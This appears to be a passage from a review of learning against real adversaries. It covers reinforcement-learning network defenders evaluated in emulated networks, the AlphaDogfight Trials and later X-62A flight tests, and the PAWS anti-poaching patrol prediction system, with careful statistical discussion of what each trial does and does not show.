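Training with imperfect alerts helped a lot, but against the Guided attacker every automated defender still did worse than doing nothing. With staff present, the better of the two learned defenders would be worth switching on only if losses from captured machines counted 3.4 times as much. Against the Exploratory attacker, that defender beat doing nothing by an average of about 2,800 across the two conditions. This advantage is likely but not certain, because the defender's results varied widely and, with roughly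 eight episodes in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 1,300. The figures for human defenders are also rough, because only three people faced the Guided attacker and two the Exploratory one.

Tests in the MAL Simulator had predicted part of this. When alerts were imperfect, the defender trained with such alerts had the lowest cost, followed by the fixed rule and then the defender trained with perfect alerts. These three ranked in the same order in all four conditions on the emulated network. But doing nothing was by far the worst choice in the simulator, while on the emulated network it came first against the Guided attacker and second against the Exploratory one. A likely reason is that simulated attackers worked through the network until they ran out of steps, whereas Lore's Guided setting left most machines alone. A developer who relied on the simulator would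 have installed the defender trained with imperfect alerts, which had twice the cost of no defence against the Guided attacker with staff present.

Nyberg and colleagues also list mistakes that show how easily a trial can mislead. In some early rounds Lore was not working properly, and they credited their defenders with stopping it until they noticed that doing nothing also scored well. The first version of the blocking action also cut the machine off from the monitoring server, so the defender could not see what happened on it. Simulated staff switched machines back on after the defender had powered them off. The researchers fixed these problems but discovered others too late. They had accidentally left the monitoring software off the machine where Lore started, so no defender could see Lore there or remove it. The defenders also never saw one type of attack step that they had learned to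 expect in the simulator.

### Three days of training in an emulated network

Du and Kiekintveld avoided these mismatches between simulator and network by training their system, FOE-Dreamer, in the emulated network itself. FOE-Dreamer is the defender of the eight-machine example network. Nyberg and colleagues had found only a handful of earlier studies that trained this way, all with fewer than ten machines.

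Every episode starts after the intruder has gained a foothold on a public server. The intruder is one of two scripted attackers, both of which probe for decoys. The cautious attacker withdraws at the first suspicious result. The opportunistic attacker tolerates such results when the target is valuable, so it may attack a decoy. The defender is not told which attacker it faces.

FOE-Dreamer learns a model of the network and, like other Dreamer agents, practises inside it, using imagined rollouts of 30 steps. The model separately summarises what the defender's own actions change (such as which machines are isolated), the activity of ordinary users, and the attacker's recent behaviour. The summary of the attacker comes from an opponent model, which uses only the defender's last ten observations and actions. The policy receives everything except the summary of user activity.

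The separation is meant to prevent mistakes about cause and effect. If alerts rise just as an employee logs in and the defender isolates a server, a model with a single summary might learn that isolating servers causes alerts. Tests on held-out episodes suggest that the separation mostly worked. The summary of user activity explained 72% to 79% of the variation in that activity, while the summary of the defender's effects explained only 14% to 18%. The separation cannot be complete, because isolating a server disconnects its users, so the defender's actions affect user activity.

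Each training run lasted three days and used eight copies of the network. At five seconds a step, that allows at most about 415,000 steps, or 4,100 episodes. Restoring the machines after each episode takes another 35 to 90 seconds, which lowers the limit to between 3,500 and 3,900 episodes, and any pause for computation lowers it further. Nyberg and colleagues' learned defenders had nearly five times as many steps, but in simulation. A company that suffers one serious intrusion a week would still need about 70 years to see 3,700 intrusions.

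Du and Kiekintveld trained every learning defender five times with different random seeds. They compared these with Rainbow and IQN, two model-free methods related to DQN, and with some defenders that do not learn. The expert rules place one decoy on a public server and another on an internal one. They isolate any machine where an intruder touches a decoy or triggers an alert about gaining extra privileges, and reboot it once if it then stays quiet. The table shows the average loss per episode (the total reward with its sign reversed), so lower is better.

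| Defender | Loss against the cautious attacker | Loss against the opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| FOE-Dreamer without separate user activity | 62 | 48 |
| Plain learned model (no opponent model either) | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow | 102 | 76 |
| IQN | 118 | 84 |
| Expert rules | 138 | 88 |
| Random actions | 152 | 242 |
| No action | 178 | 285 |

FOE-Dreamer's loss was about half of Rainbow's against both attackers. The expert rules did little better than random actions against the cautious attacker, probably because they respond only after an intruder touches a decoy, which this attacker tries to avoid.

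Training on running machines also exposed the defender to the time each action takes, which many simulators leave out. Isolating a machine took less than a second, while rebooting one took two to six seconds, so the defender learned to prefer isolation when the two actions were otherwise equally good.

### Which parts produced the gain

Du and Kiekintveld removed parts of FOE-Dreamer one after another to see how much each contributed. Against the cautious attacker, the gap between FOE-Dreamer and Rainbow is 54 points. The plain learned model accounts for 24 of them, the opponent model for 16 and the separation of user activity for 14. Against the opportunistic attacker, the gap is 38 points, and the same three parts account for 18, 10 and 10 respectively.

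The total gap of 54 is much more certain than its division into three parts. With five runs per defender, the gap has a standard error of about 9, while the parts have standard errors of 11, 9 and 6. The division also depends on the order in which the components were removed. Du and Kiekintveld never tested the separation of user activity without the opponent model, so its contribution alone is unknown.

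The 24 points can't be attributed to practice in imagination alone, either. The plain learned model differs from Rainbow in other ways, such as training a policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value. Rainbow and IQN date from around 2018, and model-free methods have become much more efficient since. Du and Kiekintveld did not include a newer one such as BBF, which might have closed part of the gap.

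The three-day budget also leaves out the search for good settings. Du and Kiekintveld tried different values for model size, the length of imagined rollouts and other settings, and chose from those that gave the lowest losses on the same testbed. A company training on its own network would have to run such a search through further intrusions, or use settings chosen for a different network.

### Labels that a real attacker does not supply

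The opponent model learned from labels giving the attacker's true next action and target at every step, which no real defender has. Training the model this way requires these labels, but the finished defender works without them. Rainbow and IQN received no such labels.

The plain learned model, the only version of the system trained without the labels, had a loss of 78. The separation of user activity also relies on the labels, which help the model tell an attacker from a user. Du and Kiekintveld give this as their reason for not testing the separation alone. The experiment therefore shows only a 24-point advantage over Rainbow, or about 24%, for a defender that never learns what the attacker did, compared with 53% for the full system.

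Even the plain version relied on rewards that the experimenters could calculate only because they controlled the attacker. A company could get both the labels and the rewards by hiring testers to attack its network and recording everything they did, but the opponent model would then learn how those testers behave.

### Two scripts and no real intruder

The choice of attackers casts more doubt on the results than the labels do. Both attackers followed fixed scripts, and the defender faced the same two in training and in the final test. The results therefore show that a defender can learn to recognise and handle two familiar opponents within three days, but they do not measure the opponent gap. Du and Kiekintveld acknowledge that they have not shown the defender can handle a new type of attacker or one that learns.

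The two scripts differ mainly in how they react to decoys, which the defender can deploy. An intruder who left at the first decoy and returned a week later by another route would fit neither script. In the MAL Simulator, the unfamiliar attacker that troubled every defender moved faster than the training attackers and preferred a route that set off fewer alerts. Hicks and colleagues recommend training against attackers that vary, switch strategies and adapt, but note that most cyber-defence environments still use fixed attackers.

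FOE-Dreamer sometimes failed even against familiar attackers. Against the opportunistic attacker, it occasionally used both of its decoys in the first 30 steps and had none left when the intruder moved to another machine. Against the cautious attacker, it sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting machines before it had identified the attacker, which disrupted users for no benefit. A sudden burst of user activity could temporarily confuse the model. When an intruder tampered with a scheduled task, no alert appeared until the task next ran, so no policy could have reacted earlier. Du and Kiekintveld have not yet counted how often each failure happens.

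They call their testbed an "operational network", by which they mean an emulated network that runs real software, with scripted users and attackers. They warn that three days of training, which was enough there, might not be enough on a live network, and they have not tested the system on networks of 50 or more machines. In both their trial and Nyberg and colleagues', programs did all the attacking, and the only human participants were the five log analysts, who were defending.

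## Air combat: from simulated dogfights to flight tests

In air combat, learned policies have fought people who were trying to beat them, first in simulation and later in real aircraft. A program can fly millions of simulated fights, but flight tests include few because each real fight requires aircraft, fuel, pilots and safety rules.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In September 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began a contest to test whether programs could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. The eight teams ranged from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin to Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers at Johns Hopkins University built the simulated arena and ran the contest. Both sides flew F-16 fighters, and the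 open-source program JSBSim calculated how each aircraft responded to its controls.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) gives the scoring rules. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the attacker's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − d)/2,500, which is 1 at 500 feet and 0.4 at 2,000 feet. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet. A fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

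The organisers gave the teams practice opponents of increasing skill. Zombie flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. Rosie made small changes of height and speed on a timer. BUD FSM identified the stage of the fight and gave a scripted response, roughly as a novice pilot might. AlphaMav0, which stood in for an expert, learned by self-play. Each new version trained against a store of older versions, facing the more skilled ones more often. Once it won often enough, it joined the store and the next version began training.

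In November 2019 and January 2020 the teams' programs fought these opponents, and in May 2020 they fought one another. The final took place online over three days in August 2020. Heron's program beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4 and then fought a human pilot, call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset, lost all five fights and never got a shot on target.

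### The unit behind "4 billion"

Reports of the match often stated how much Heron's program had practised, but in different units. The newsletter article *AI Versus Ace* reported 4 billion dogfights, equal to about 12 years of combat experience, while the news site DIGIT reported over 4 billion simulations. Twelve years is about 379 million seconds, so 4 billion dogfights in that time would average less than a tenth of a second each.

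The figure makes sense as a count of steps. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), the interviewer recalled an earlier statement of 4 billion steps over five weeks, and Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, explained that the steps were units of time, which he thought were 100 milliseconds each. One of Heron's engineers, quoted by Aviation Today (2020), likewise said that the program controlled the aircraft about ten times a second. At that rate, 4 billion steps last 12.7 years. Since no fight could exceed five minutes, this amounts to at least 1.3 million fights, or 6.7 million if the average fight lasted one minute.

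Darcey also said that the finished program had 31 years of flight time, which does not match the figure of 4 billion steps. At ten steps a second, 31 years would be 9.8 billion steps. He may have included earlier training, or the steps may have been longer than he remembered. On either figure, the program had more than a decade of practice and over a million fights, but far fewer than a billion. The figure of 4 billion steps is close to the total for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

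Heron did not need to use samples efficiently because the simulator produced them so fast. Four billion steps over five weeks is about 1,300 a second, or 132 times the speed of real flight. The team began with soft actor-critic, a method that stores old samples and reuses them, but its results stopped improving. They then switched to proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that discards each batch of fights after use. Discarding fights would have been a serious drawback for a learner with few real encounters.

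Heron's program trained against other versions of itself in a league like AlphaStar's, with a simple reward based mainly on the angle and distance to the target. Its best-known tactic was to fly straight at the opponent and fire head-on. Darcey said nobody had programmed this. He thought the versions in the league had become so good at conventional manoeuvres that their fights kept ending in draws, which favoured any version that could win in the first pass. If so, the program learned the tactic in response to other versions in the league, without ever fighting a human pilot.

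### The runner-up's thirty opponents

Pope and colleagues built Lockheed Martin's entry, PHANG-MAN, from several policies. One manoeuvred to get behind the opponent and stay there. Another took the most damaging shots and accepted more risk, while a third generally held a safe scoring position. A selector policy chose among the three ten times a second, and the chosen policy moved the controls 50 times a second. The developers designed the rewards by hand with advice from pilots, because hits alone were too rare to learn from.

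PHANG-MAN trained against itself and thirty other opponents, which included scripts, its own earlier versions, and imitations of the other teams' entries. Training began with easy opponents and added harder ones once PHANG-MAN was winning more than half its fights. After that, it fought the opponents it had difficulty beating more often, but no single opponent could take up more than 11.7% of the fights.

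Each of the three flying policies took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week. The team used a rented machine with 64 processors and eight graphics chips, but calculating the flight physics still limited the training speed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) reports a similar 18 to 21 days per program in a later project that used the same flight model. Greater realism therefore reduces how much a program can practise, as it also does in emulated networks.

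Pope and colleagues chose which version of their program to enter by testing each one in 100 fights against each of three opponents that resembled earlier versions of rival programs. The chosen version won 191 of its 300 fights and lost 57, but it lost the final to Heron's program by 16 to 4. The final used the same simulator as the tests, so the environment gap cannot explain the loss.

Heron's program was very strong, with 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Darcey said it was also significantly better in the August final than the program Heron would have entered in April. Lockheed Martin's team had prepared for its rivals as they had been earlier, and had not predicted the defeat from its tests. Pools of opponents work better when they resemble the opponent that will actually be faced. A later section examines this condition through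 experiments on hedging.

### What the simulator left out

The programs knew the opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health at every moment, and the simulator added no sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues call this perfect information unrealistic. In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, fighter instructor Justin Lee explains that the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the other pilot is doing. Banger had to do this through a headset, whereas Heron's program received the information directly. The simulation did spare Banger the physical strain of repeated turns at nine times the force of gravity.

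Heron's usual tactic also depended on how the contest's developers defined a win. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the program sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, whereas pilots in training normally stay at least 500 feet apart and may not attack head-on. In real combat, a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The simulated fight ended as soon as one aircraft ran out of health, so the winner was never at risk of hitting wreckage. Hicks and colleagues would call this a modelling gap, because more accurate flight physics would not have corrected it.

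Tiny numerical differences could also change a result. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics chips. They suspected the chips rounded numbers differently. But the network acted 50 times a second, and each action changed the situation in which it chose the next one. If every step enlarged a difference by 1%, it would grow a million times larger in 28 seconds. PHANG-MAN won some fights on one type of chip that it lost on another.

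The team dealt with this by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the actions to two, and by training the policies in that form. A real aircraft differs from its simulator by much more than one part in a million, so an individual fight could easily have a different winner. The overall win rate may be less fragile, since it stays the same if small disturbances reverse equal numbers of wins and losses. Finding out whether the larger differences of real flight favour one side would require fights both in simulation and in real aircraft.

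### Flights in the X-62A

The first such flights used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Safety pilots sit in the cockpit and can switch off the program flying the aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory announced 12 flights in December 2022. On these flights, DARPA's programs dogfought computer-generated opponents, and the laboratory's programs fought a simulated adversary at longer range.

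Flying a real aircraft against a simulated opponent is a good way to study the environment gap, because the air, engine and controls are real while the opponent can behave as it did in training. An official on the laboratory's project said it was critical to fly the programs "to validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". The announcement does not give the size of that difference. According to the announcement, the teams used flight data to correct both the programs and the mathematical models of the aircraft, and could fly an updated program within hours.

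DARPA's effort continued until September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. That is a lot of change for a program that already worked in simulation, but the count is a poor measure of the environment gap because it does not separate corrections to the learned policies from changes to safety limits or to the software that connects a program to the aircraft.

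In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* reports that, as of April 2024, the Defense Department had not disclosed who won. The article quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who had said after a DARPA briefing that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". Kendall gave no numbers and did not say whether the fights took place in simulation or in the air. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that two weeks after that article, Kendall flew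 in an F-16 that pursued a crewed jet under a program's control.

The next tests addressed one of AlphaDogfight's largest simplifications by replacing supplied information about the target with data from a real sensor. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, dates these tests to April 2026. The X-62A carried a pod that detects the heat of other aircraft, and a program used the pod's data to steer towards a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. The company does not give the number of attempts or explain how it trained the program.

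### What a short run of successes can prove

Five wins in five sounds conclusive, but a fairly even contest can produce it. If the program had a 55% chance of winning each fight, it would win all five with a probability of 0.55⁵, or about one in 20. At any lower chance, a clean sweep would be rarer still. By the usual convention, the result therefore puts the win rate above about 55% with 95% confidence. For n successes in a row, the lower limit is

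0.05^(1/n).

The table applies this formula and converts the numbers to flights at the rate of the April 2026 tests, 27 intercepts in eight flights.

| Successes without a failure | Success rate is above (95% confidence) | Flights at the April 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 2 |
| 27 | 89% | 8 |
| 59 | 95% | 18 |
| 299 | 99% | 89 |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | About 890 |

The limit of 89% for the intercepts holds only if the program made 27 attempts and all of them succeeded. With 30 attempts and three failures, the limit would be 76%. The formula also assumes that the attempts were independent. This is doubtful because intercepts on one flight share the same weather and software, and perhaps the same pilot in the target aircraft. At the extreme, if all the intercepts on a flight succeed or fail together, there were only eight independent trials and the limit is 69%.

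Banger also changed tactics between fights, so the five were not identical trials. According to DeMay and colleagues, Banger used conventional tactics at first and lost quickly. In the fifth fight Banger turned sharply away from the head-on passes and survived longer, but still lost. The contest rules did not allow the program to learn during the tournament, so only the human could adapt, and Banger tried the new approach only once. A 55% limit on the average over five fights is therefore weak evidence of the program's chances in a tenth or twentieth fight against someone who had worked out how it flew.

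It also applies to only one pilot. As evidence about the share of pilots the program would usually beat, the match is a sample of one, for which the formula gives a lower limit of 5%. A 5–0 win does not show how good a program is, either. PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0, but Heron's program then beat PHANG-MAN 16–4. Their identical 5–0 scores against pilots gave no sign of this difference. The twenty fights between the programs were enough to show it, because if the two had been equally good, a result at least that favourable to Heron would have occurred about once in 170 such contests.

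Similar arithmetic shows how many flights it would take to measure the environment gap directly. Suppose a program wins 90% of its fights against a particular simulated opponent in the simulator, a rate known precisely from repeated runs, but only 80% against the same opponent when flying the real aircraft. Detecting that drop with 80% probability and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm would take about 85 fights in the air. At the April 2026 rate of 3.4 encounters a flight, that is 25 flights, slightly more than DARPA's effort made in ten months.

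Engineers can learn more from a flight than its final score by feeding the recorded control movements into the simulator and comparing the simulated path with the real one, which gives them thousands of measurements. This works well for physics but not for a pilot's choices. Ten minutes of recorded flying contain thousands of sensor readings but perhaps three or four tactical decisions, all by the same person.

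### Opponents who follow safety rules

The people in the other aircraft had agreed to take part, and everyone wanted to land safely. The program's developers had to show that it obeyed combat training rules and avoided collisions. In the April 2026 tests, the T-38 served as a target, and Lockheed Martin reports no attempt by its pilot to fight back. The flights therefore provide much more evidence about the environment gap than about the opponent gap. They are good evidence that a program can control a fighter, stay within its limits and use a real sensor, but they provide little evidence of how it would do against a pilot who wants to shoot it down.

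Safety rules can also exclude the very tactic that won in simulation. Under AlphaDogfight's scoring, an aircraft does more damage the closer it gets. Suppose it keeps its aim through a straight head-on pass at constant closing speed. If it breaks off at 2,000 feet, the closest distance in the 2023 flights, it does only 16% of the damage it would do by continuing to 500 feet:

(3,000 − 2,000)² / (3,000 − 500)² = 0.16.

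Under flight-test rules, a program that relied on those passes would have to win another way. Its opponent also knows the rules and can safely ignore banned moves that would be dangerous in a war. Even a long record of such fights would therefore reflect conditions slightly different from those of real combat.

Air forces have always trained human pilots under similar restrictions, so one could reasonably argue that a program should not have to pass a harder test. Aviation Today describes the aggressor squadrons whose pilots play the enemy in exercises. Every fighter pilot enters a first real battle having fought only colleagues, and governments accept this because the alternative is no practice at all. The argument is persuasive about safety rules, since nobody can require a program to prove itself against an enemy who is really shooting.

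The comparison is weaker when the enemy does something new. A human pilot can notice that an opponent is not behaving like the colleagues at home and change tactics, as Banger did in the fifth fight. AlphaDogfight's programs could switch between moves they already knew but could not learn new ones during the contest. Darcey acknowledged that Heron's program would respond badly if it had a human wingman who did not make the head-on passes it expected. Success in exercises is therefore better evidence of combat ability for a pilot, who keeps learning, than for a policy that stays fixed until its developers retrain it.

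Exercises could provide far better evidence about opponents than the flights so far. James Holmes, then the general in charge of the Air Force's combat aircraft, told Aviation Today that he wanted to try dogfighting programs first in aggressor squadrons, against crewed aircraft. Trainees would then fight the same program many times, compare notes and have good reason to look for its weaknesses. One contractor planned to fly more than 3,000 aggressor sorties a year, which at one fight per sortie would provide as many encounters as the last row of the table. The pilots would be trying to win, though they would all come from the same air force, with the same training and safety rules.

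### Beyond visual range

There is only one X-62A, which limits how many real encounters it can supply. DARPA (2026) reports that a program has begun flying an ordinary F-16 in Florida, as part of a project called VENOM. Several of these F-16s now carry a kit that connects the program to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can take back control with a switch. Several aircraft can collect samples faster than one, and they can also fly together.

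DARPA plans to use combat programs for fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, where pilots find each other by radar and fire missiles from many miles away. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that programs now routinely fly mock dogfights at close range and describes longer-range combat as the next step. James Valpiani, who managed the project for DARPA when the flights began, said many hard questions remained about how well combat programs would perform in war and how far people could trust them.

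Simulators are less reliable at these distances because the outcome depends so much on sensors. A radar's range determines who detects whom first, when a missile can lock on, and how long the missile can follow its target. Pierron and Lahire point out that the performance of military radars is usually secret, so academic researchers have to guess it. Half of the 22 studies in their main table do not model radar. Most studies also match identical aircraft against each other, although a real enemy would probably fly a different aircraft.

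A military laboratory knows its own radars but not everything about the enemy's, which affects both gaps. Wrong guesses about the enemy's equipment, such as a radar's range, belong to the environment gap, while wrong guesses about the enemy's choices, such as when to switch the radar on or start jamming the other side's, belong to the opponent gap. An air force that has developed a new form of jamming has good reason to keep it secret until a war starts. The other side would then omit it from the list of actions behind any equilibrium policy, and colleagues who play the enemy in exercises would be unable to practise it.

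## Records of real adversaries: wildlife patrols

Poachers in national parks are real adversaries rather than volunteers in an experiment. They set wire snares, hide them from rangers and risk arrest. Rangers in some parks have logged what they find for more than a decade. The best-known programme to use these records is the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), which Milind Tambe, Fei Fang, Lily Xu and others have developed since 2014 with park authorities and conservation groups.

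### From ranger records to patrol plans

Rangers on patrol carry GPS trackers and record the snares, cartridges, campsites and animals they find. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) divides each park into one-kilometre squares and the calendar into three-month periods. For each square in each period, it lists fixed features, such as slope, animal density and distance to the nearest road, village and patrol post, and how far rangers travelled there in the previous period. The label is 1 if rangers found signs of poaching and 0 if they did not. The program trains on three years of records and predicts the fourth.

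Finds are rare. In Uganda, six years of records contain 2,602 positive labels out of 18,254 for Murchison Falls National Park and 937 out of 19,864 for Queen Elizabeth National Park. Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia has only 155 out of 43,269.

The planning stage treats patrols as a game in which rangers commit to a plan and poachers respond. PAWS estimates the poachers' behaviour from the records rather than assuming that they respond perfectly. For each square, the predictor gives a curve relating distance patrolled to the chance of a find. The planner chooses routes that start and end at a patrol post and have the highest total chance of finds. It can also subtract a penalty where the prediction is uncertain, much like the pessimistic methods for fixed logs.

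Xu, Gholami and colleagues report that this penalty increases snare detection by an average of 30%. That figure comes from scoring the plans with the same penalised formula that the cautious planner maximises, not from patrols on the ground, so the cautious plan could not have scored lower. Real patrols also depart from any computed route. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reports that prescribing an exact path was unrealistic because Srepok's rangers follow clues such as trampled grass.

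### What the records miss

Suppose a park has 40 squares near patrol posts and 60 remote ones. Poachers have set one snare in each of 8 near squares (20%) and 18 remote squares (30%). Rangers visit 30 near squares and 20 remote ones, chosen without regard to where the snares are, and miss half the snares in the squares they visit. In each area, they visit an average of six squares with snares and find three of the snares.

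| | Near squares | Remote squares |
|---|---|---|
| True share with a snare | 20% | 30% |
| Estimate if unvisited squares count as empty | 3/40 = 7.5% | 3/60 = 5% |
| Estimate from visited squares only | 3/30 = 10% | 3/20 = 15% |
| Same, corrected for the half that rangers miss | 20% | 30% |

The crude method gives an estimate of 6% for the whole park, but the true figure is 26%. It also ranks the two parts in the wrong order, so a planner would send more patrols to the near squares and collect less evidence about the remote ones. Leaving out unvisited squares corrects the order, but only because rangers miss the same share of snares everywhere. If they found one in four snares in the remote part, the estimate there would be 7.5% and the order would be wrong again.

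Assuming that patrols miss only half the snares is optimistic. In a forest experiment with deliberately placed snares, *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring* found an overall detection probability of 0.2, even though the teams could search wherever they thought best. Ibbett, Milner-Gulland and colleagues warn that more searching may not improve detection dramatically in tropical forest. At a detection rate of 0.2, a visit that finds no snare lowers the probability that a remote square contains one from 30% to only 26%.

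To allow for snares that rangers missed, Xu, Gholami and colleagues train up to 20 predictors on different subsets of the records. Each subset keeps every find but drops the blank records from squares where rangers travelled less than some minimum distance. Modelling missed snares explicitly is harder with so little data. Nguyen et al. (2016) built such a model, CAPTURE, from 12 years of records. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues compared it with a group of simple decision trees on records from 2015. Rangers had found poaching in 65% of the squares that the trees flagged but in only 18% of those that CAPTURE flagged, although CAPTURE flagged a larger share of the squares where rangers had found poaching.

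In *Generative AI Against Poaching*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) returned to the explicit approach with a neural network that adjusts a simple linear prediction. It scored 0.411 in Murchison Falls, where the best alternative scored 0.384, and 0.205 in Queen Elizabeth, where the best alternative scored 0.186. A perfect score is 1. The scores compare predictions with recorded finds, so they don't measure how well the model predicts snares that nobody found. Kong and colleagues describe field pilots as a future step.

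Information from people outside the patrols can fill some gaps in the records. *A Wrinkle in Space-Time* (Dilkina, 2026) used maps made with local participants to study the illegal trade in pangolin scales in Cameroon, and identified possible trafficking hotspots missing from existing records.

### Field tests with hidden predictions

Kar and colleagues ran the first field test of these predictions in Queen Elizabeth National Park. Rangers spent a month patrolling two areas of about nine square kilometres each, which the model rated as risky and rangers had seldom visited. They recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, including a poached elephant and a cache of ten antelope snares, compared with a historical average of 2.3 a month in and around those areas. But 19 of the 25 were signs of trespassing. The test also had no comparison group, and extra patrols in a seldom-visited area would probably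 have found more than usual whatever the model predicted.

Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2017), in *Taking it for a Test Drive*, added a comparison group. Rangers patrolled 27 areas of the same size for five months without knowing which ones the model rated as high risk. They made 15 snare observations over 130 kilometres in the five high-risk areas and four over 322 kilometres in the 22 low-risk ones, so the rate per kilometre was about nine times as high in the high-risk areas. However, all 15 came from two of the high-risk areas, and three low-risk areas also had snares. If the five areas with snares had been distributed at random among the 27, two or more would have fallen in the high-risk group about 22% of the time.

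Xu, Gholami and colleagues ran larger tests with three risk groups, again without telling the rangers which group each block was in. In Murchison Falls they chose blocks of four square kilometres that rangers had rarely patrolled. In Srepok they excluded the more heavily patrolled half of the sanctuary, then chose five blocks of nine square kilometres from each risk group, partly by the park manager's criteria. The table gives the number of squares with poaching signs out of the number patrolled.

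| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None found |

The Srepok results are more convincing than those from Murchison Falls. In the first Srepok trial, rangers covered between 2.3 and 2.8 kilometres per square in every group, so differences in effort cannot explain the differences in what they found. In Murchison Falls, rangers walked about 5 kilometres per square in the high-risk group and little more than 2 in the others. Per 100 kilometres walked, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk squares, 10.4 medium-risk squares and 5.2 low-risk squares. This measure is biased against the high-risk group, because a square counts only once however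 far rangers walk in it, but it suggests that longer searches produced part of the group's apparent success.

During the first month in Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a usual month. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the increase was due to the predictions. The sanctuary had also more than doubled its ranger force since 2016.

All these trials tested whether the model could predict where rangers would find snares. None compared poaching under PAWS patrols with poaching under ordinary ones, which a test of the patrol policy would require. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), developers were building PAWS into SMART, the record-keeping software that more than 800 protected areas use.

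### How poachers respond to patrols

A patrol can reduce poaching by removing snares or by discouraging poachers from returning. The second effect, *deterrence*, is hard to measure from patrol records. Suppose a square contains ten snares and each kilometre of searching finds half of those that remain. The first kilometre finds five and the second finds 2.5 on average, so doubling the effort lowers the finds per kilometre from 5 to 3.75 even if no poacher has reacted. In *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2018) simulated poaching and patrols and concluded that the usual plots of finds per unit of effort against effort are not reliable evidence of deterrence.

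Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, therefore accounted for current effort. They used records from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls for 2010 to 2016 and modelled the log-odds of a find in square i as

aᵢ + β × (current patrol effort) + γ × (past patrol effort),

where aᵢ is the square's own attractiveness to poachers. A negative γ means fewer finds after heavier patrolling. It was negative in all eight combinations of park and time period that they tried. An increase of one standard deviation in past effort went with a fall of between 4% and 26% in the odds of a find.

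They also replaced past effort with past finds, since poachers seldom see rangers but notice missing snares. Only 111 of the 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth were of poachers in person. Past finds had the larger effect in six of the eight combinations, with falls of up to 40%. Some of this may not be deterrence, because a snare that rangers removed last season is no longer there to find, even if the poacher's habits have not changed.

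That paper has weaker evidence that poachers move elsewhere, known as *displacement*. In Queen Elizabeth, rangers were more likely to find poaching in a square if they had recently found it in the surrounding squares. Xu, Perrault and colleagues interpret this as poachers moving away from patrols, but the same pattern would appear if poachers worked one part of the park for several months. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021), whose planning method a later section covers, used past patrols in neighbouring squares instead of past finds. It reports more poaching after heavier patrols in those squares at an interval of one month, which is better evidence of displacement.

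Deterrence can also spread through people whom rangers never meet. Lam et al. (2023), in *Using a crime prevention framework to evaluate tiger counter poaching*, studied a rainforest in Southeast Asia where Cambodian poachers made fewer attempts after rangers improved their work. They suggest that poachers shared less detailed knowledge with their peers and that home communities learned of the higher risk of arrest. A model that includes only effects on neighbouring squares would miss both. A warning may help even without a patrol. *The effect of warning signs on the presence of snare traps* reports that rangers found snares on fewer patrol days after signs went up in one part of a Ugandan rainforest, while a part without signs showed no clear change.

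### Learning while patrols continue

A new park may have almost no records. Using a simulator based on real poaching data, Xu, Bondi and colleagues found in *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (2020) that a planner relying only on past records would need six years of data to identify the ten most important of 100 squares. They first considered sending patrols wherever the predictions were least certain, but conservation experts told them that rangers could not patrol purely to gather data because they had to stop poaching now.

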